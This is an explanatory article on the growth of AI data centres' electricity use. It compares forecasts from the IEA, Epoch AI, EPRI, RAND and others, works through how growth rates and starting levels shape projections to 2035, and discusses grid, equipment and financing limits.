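From about 2029, the growth rate of AI's electricity use will matter more than how much electricity AI uses today. Before then, halving today's level would lower the total more than halving the growth rate. By 2035, growth of 25% a year would take AI to about 4% of the world's electricity, while growth of 50% a year, the rate in 2025, would take it to about 21%. Shortages of equipment, grid connections and money will probably slow growth well before AI's share reaches 21%.

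### A small share that is growing fast

Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate of electricity use, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the amount used over time. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that they use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that all computing uses about 6%. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) says data centres aren't among the three largest causes of rising world demand. World demand rose by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh, and data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of the increase.

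People who expect AI to need much more electricity start from its growth rate. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those focused on AI used 50% more. All data centres together used 485 TWh. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that in November 2026 the IEA projected about 1,000 TWh by 2030. Reaching that level would require growth of 15.6% a year, slightly slower than the 17% in 2025.

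For AI, the expected slowdown is much larger. In April 2026 the IEA projected that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, an average growth of about 25% a year. Five more years at 50% would multiply it by 7.6. For electricity use to only triple, growth would have to fall quickly, for example from 40% in 2026 to 30%, 25%, 18% and then 12% in 2030. The IEA also assumed in its solar scenarios that growth would slow almost as soon as each edition appeared, and it was wrong. Its AI projection has better support, because the IEA can point to shortages that are already holding back construction.

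A region with many data centres can run short of electricity while AI's share of the world total is still tiny. In the United States, data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection of 325–580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7–12%. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's November projections.

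### How soon could the share become large?

The growth rates give a rough starting level for AI's energy use. If AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025 and all other data centres grew by 5%, the AI-focused ones used about 165 TWh that year. If the others grew by 10%, the estimate drops to about 107 TWh, and if they didn't grow at all, it rises to 210 TWh. The starting level is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two.

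The table shows AI's electricity use in three cases. The percentages are AI's share of world electricity use if all other use grows by 2.5% a year.

| Year | 25% growth | 50% growth | 50% growth from half the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 165 TWh (0.6%) | 165 TWh (0.6%) | 83 TWh (0.3%) |
| 2027 | 258 TWh (0.9%) | 371 TWh (1.2%) | 186 TWh (0.6%) |
| 2030 | 504 TWh (1.5%) | 1,253 TWh (3.8%) | 627 TWh (1.9%) |
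| 2035 | 1,537 TWh (4.1%) | 9,515 TWh (21%) | 4,757 TWh (12%) |

Halving the starting level gives a lower total in 2027 than halving the growth rate. The two cases are equal after 3.8 years, and by 2035 the one with the lower start and faster growth uses three times as much electricity as the other.

The formula for the time to reach a threshold shows the same thing over longer periods. World electricity use was about 28,500 TWh in 2025.

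| Starting level and growth rate | Years to 10% of today's world use | Years to all of it | Extra years if the start is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres: 485 TWh, 17% | 11 | 26 | 4.4 |
| AI-focused centres: 165 TWh, 25% | 13 | 23 | 3.1 |
| AI-focused centres: 165 TWh, 50% | 7 | 13 | 1.7 |

Halving the starting level delays the last of these dates by less than two years, while halving the growth rate from 50% to 25% delays it by ten years. The IEA projects that world electricity use will nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. If it does, AI's electricity use, growing at 50% a year, would reach the world total only about a year later than the table shows, but that of all data centres, growing at 17% a year, would reach it more than five years later.

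These dates show that starting from a share of 0.6% wouldn't keep AI's electricity use low for long if fast growth continued. They aren't forecasts, because people won't give up all other uses of electricity for AI. The small-share argument is sound for decisions about the next two or three years. But a power station takes several years to build and then runs for decades, so the growth rate matters far more to anyone deciding whether to build one.

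### Why power grows more slowly than computing

The average power that a training run needs is

P = C / (η · t)

where C is the number of operations, η is the number of operations the equipment performs per joule of energy, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Companies can therefore increase training compute faster than power if their chips become more efficient or their runs become longer.

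The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, worked out the effect with Epoch AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses growth in training compute of fourfold a year, 40% better chip efficiency and 26% longer runs:

4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27

Power should therefore grow about 2.3-fold a year. This is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for leading models, whose training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. In the early 2020s, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a system that drew 22 megawatts. In 2025, xAI used a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts for Grok 3.

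Data on the largest data centres give a separate check on the efficiency figure. Their computing power has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second implies that computing power per watt rose by about 43% a year, close to the 40% for individual chips.

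Chip efficiency has also improved at a similar pace for a long time. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that it doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000, or 54% a year, and every 2.6 years afterwards, or 31% a year (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*). Nvidia's B200 chip, which came two years after the H100, was about 60% more efficient, an improvement of 27% a year.

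Longer runs are a less dependable way to save power. EPRI and Epoch expect run length to grow by only 10–20% a year and chip efficiency by 33–52%. If training compute still grows 4.2-fold a year, power has to grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold, and the largest training run in 2030 would need 4–16 GW. But companies might respond to shorter runs by accepting slower growth in training compute. If power and run length both stopped growing, chips that became 40% more efficient each year would allow training compute to grow by only 40% a year.

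Training the leading models uses only part of AI's electricity. Epoch estimated in 2025 that companies divided their power about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. The length of individual training runs hardly affects total electricity use, because chips that finish one job start another. Total AI computing power has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, power capacity should grow about 1.9-fold a year.

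The IEA's satellite tracking fits that estimate. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth of at least 2.1-fold a year. Electricity use by AI-focused centres rose only 1.5-fold in 2025, probably in part because operators fill new buildings gradually and chips rarely run at full power. Electricity use could therefore keep rising quickly for a year or two after construction slows.

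### Does better efficiency reduce electricity use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people had found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Koomey and colleagues disagree with people who expect every improvement in computer chips to raise energy use in the same way, since energy is only one of the costs of computing.

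Suppose a new chip does 40% more work per joule and electricity makes up 10% of the cost of computing. The total cost of a computation then falls by about 3%. If each 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, people do 6% more computing, and electricity use falls by 24%. But new chips usually have other advantages too. If performance per dollar rises by 49%, as it has in recent years, the total cost of a computation falls by a third. Demand grows to 2.2 times its earlier level and electricity use rises by 59%, mostly because the chips do more work per dollar rather than because they save energy.

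With these figures, electricity use rises if a 1% price cut increases demand by more than about 0.84%. AI demand has probably responded much more strongly than that. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have had to do 15 times as many for AI's electricity use to rise by 50%. Major AI companies reported about three times as many active users. Much of the remaining growth probably came from training and from tasks such as making videos or running AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

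Answering even large numbers of simple questions uses little electricity. If AI models answered every conventional internet search with a short text response, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

Companies have also used efficiency gains to take on larger projects. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computing power used for similarly capable American ones. EPRI and Epoch point out that all the largest American cloud companies still announced big increases in AI investment that year. Where a data centre can't get more power, a more efficient chip may not save any electricity, because the operator can run more computations on the same supply.

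AI could also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as better control of industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. Faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% over the same period. Both effects could exceed the electricity AI itself uses, but they are harder to predict.

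### Forecasts that expected too much

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half the electricity on the American grid within a decade. In 2010, data centres used about 2%. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because they also counted office computers and other equipment, but Koomey's figure for all computing worldwide was only 6% in 2024.

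A better estimate of the starting level would have removed most of the error in Huber and Mills's forecast, even with the same growth rate. They put the internet's share at 8% in 1999, while Koomey's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated about an eighth of that. Going from 8% to 50% in ten years takes growth of 20% a year. The same growth from 1% would have given about 6% in 2009.

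Other forecasts failed because they extended a trend that was about to change. Data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, but growth then slowed. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that data centres worldwide used only 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, while doing about 6.5 times as much computing. If electricity use had kept doubling every five years, it would have tripled over those eight years.

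During the flat years, efficiency gains cancelled out fast growth in computing, but AI computing is now growing much faster than efficiency. In Masanet's estimates, computing grew by about 26% a year and the work done per unit of electricity grew by about 25%. Chips are still improving by about 40% a year, while the stock of AI computing power is growing by about 160%. Some of the earlier savings also came from moving work out of small server rooms into large, efficient data centres, and companies can't repeat that move.

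### Comparing the forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 look further apart than they are, because some cover all data centres and others only AI, and some measure capacity rather than electricity use. The figures in the table convert between capacity and electricity use by assuming that AI data centres use 60% of their power capacity on average. For the IEA's forecast that AI use will triple, the starting level is the 165 TWh estimated above.

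| Source | What the forecast covers | Forecast for 2030 | Electricity use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, world | 950 TWh | 950 TWh |
| IEA | AI-focused centres, world | Three times the 2025 level | About 500 TWh |
| Epoch AI | AI, world | Over 100 GW | Over 530 TWh |
| EPRI | AI, United States | Over 50 GW | Over 260 TWh |

Epoch's 100 GW and the IEA's tripling are therefore almost the same forecast.

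Extending recent trends gives much higher figures. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, estimated that AI data centres could need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. At 60% use, 327 GW would take about 1,700 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects for all data centres. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030 if their power demand keeps doubling every year. That is twice the 50 GW threshold that Epoch and EPRI called plausible a year earlier.

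RAND's forecast is hard to check against current figures because definitions vary. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts total AI power capacity for 2025 at about 21 GW. Epoch AI estimates about 30 GW at the end of that year. Epoch multiplies the rated power of every AI chip sold by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networks and other equipment, and assumes every chip runs at full power. If chips take three to six months to install, only about 60–80% of them were running, and the total falls to 18–24 GW. RAND's level for 2025 was therefore reasonable, but it is doubtful that capacity will grow by 73% a year, the rate needed to go from 21 to 327 GW in five years.

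The starting level matters for the American forecast too. EPRI and Epoch assumed that the United States had 5 GW of AI capacity in August 2025, about half the world's total. Half of Epoch's later world estimate would be 15 GW, three times as much. Reaching 50 GW from 5 GW in five years takes growth of 58% a year. At that rate, tripling the starting level changes the date of reaching 50 GW by 2.4 years, nearly half the forecast period.

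Mills still expects rapid growth. *The Rise of AI*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, which he directs, forecasts that AI in the United States will require at least 75 GW of new power generation by 2030, and possibly 100 GW. Those figures are for power stations, which need spare capacity. The IEA finds that a data centre with its own gas plant has to build 30–70% more generation than it needs. With that much spare capacity, 75–100 GW of generation would supply about 44–77 GW of data centres, a range that includes EPRI's 50 GW. Mills's present forecast is therefore much closer to other estimates than his 1999 forecast was.

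The Norwegian company DNV, which advises the energy industry, expects exponential growth to give way to nearly linear growth, with AI using about 3% of the world's electricity by 2040. By the estimates above, AI-focused centres added about 55 TWh in 2025. If they added the same amount every year, they would use roughly 440 TWh in 2030 and 990 TWh in 2040, or a little over 2% of the world total. The IEA's tripling requires adding 66 TWh a year, so its projection to 2030 is also much closer to a straight line than to growth of 50% a year.

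Koomey doubts forecasts of explosive growth because analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades, and because utilities may count the same project several times. A developer often asks several utilities about prices before choosing a site. If it asks five of them for 1 GW each, their forecasts may together include 5 GW for a single 1 GW data centre. Koomey and colleagues also collected the forecasts of 14 American utilities and grid operators covering about three quarters of the country's generation, and found that the forecasts typically exceeded actual generation between 2009 and 2023. The chip company Nvidia paid for that study, and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft have funded some of Koomey's other work.

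Koomey's criticism is strongest against forecasts that add up proposed projects. It is weaker against the IEA's figures for 2025, which measure electricity that data centres actually used and show 17% growth. For 2030, the IEA's total of about 1,000 TWh is the most reasonable central estimate, though AI's electricity use could easily more than triple. The Chinese report on the IEA's November outlook mentions fewer than 100 large AI projects that would together need 50 GW. At 60% of capacity, those projects alone would account for about four fifths of the increase needed for AI's electricity use to triple.

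### What could slow the growth?

The most immediate limits are grid connections and equipment. A new data centre in the United States may wait years for a connection while the grid operator studies its effects and builds new lines. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued its rarest level of alert because of the way data centres draw power, according to *Information is Power* (Maksimov, 2026). The IEA reports that an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

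Some developers build their own gas power plants to avoid the wait, but gas turbines are also scarce. Worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15–27 GW by 2030. Transformers are also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027.

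These shortages tend to make growth linear rather than stop it, because manufacturers can deliver only a limited amount of equipment each year. Growth can speed up again once they build more factories, which is why the IEA sees a chance of higher electricity use after 2030.

Better use of the existing grid could also help. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) examines 66 obstacles to American power expansion and selects 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. It estimates that removing all 17 could free 92–297 GW by then. Faster and cheaper grid connections would contribute the most, 65–130 GW. Even the low end of the total exceeds EPRI's 50 GW for American AI data centres. But RAND's figures assume quick, coordinated reforms, and other users need more electricity too.

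Data centres could also use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their annual use by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, would free 76 GW of existing American capacity. Operators have been slow to do this because interrupting large computing jobs is technically difficult. They can afford the power, since it costs much less than the chips it runs.

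Local opposition could close off the best sites. Northern Virginia became the world's largest data-centre market with the help of cheap land, cheap power and public support, but Koomey and colleagues describe growing disputes over new sites there. Rising electricity prices are part of the reason. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Where the grid has spare capacity, additional customers can lower prices by sharing its fixed costs.

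A loss of investor confidence could slow growth more suddenly than any of these, because companies now rely on outside funding for new data centres. If investors stopped providing it, companies would cancel projects within months. Existing centres would probably keep running, and electricity use would level off rather than return to its earlier level. Planetary waste heat isn't a practical limit at this scale, since even RAND's 327 GW is less than 2% of the energy the world uses now.

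### Planning for an uncertain growth rate

A utility can lose a lot of money by building for growth that never comes. American utilities invested based on forecasts from the 1970s that were too high and overlooked slower economic growth and changes in industry, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In 1983 a public power company in Washington State announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion in bonds, partly because it had misjudged future demand. Bondholders' investments lost almost 90% of their value, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

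Lawmakers and regulators now worry about a similar mistake. Levy (2025) reports that some utilities expect to need two or three times as much electricity within a few years, and that officials question whether developers will build many of the data centres in those forecasts. But building too little can cause shortages and raise prices for everyone on the grid.

Utilities have started to weight each proposed data centre by its chance of being built. Suppose a utility has signed contracts for 2 GW, each with a 90% chance of going ahead, and early proposals for another 8 GW, each with a 15% chance. It should expect about 3 GW of new demand, not 10 GW. It can then build for the contracted projects first and add capacity as developers commit money to the early proposals.
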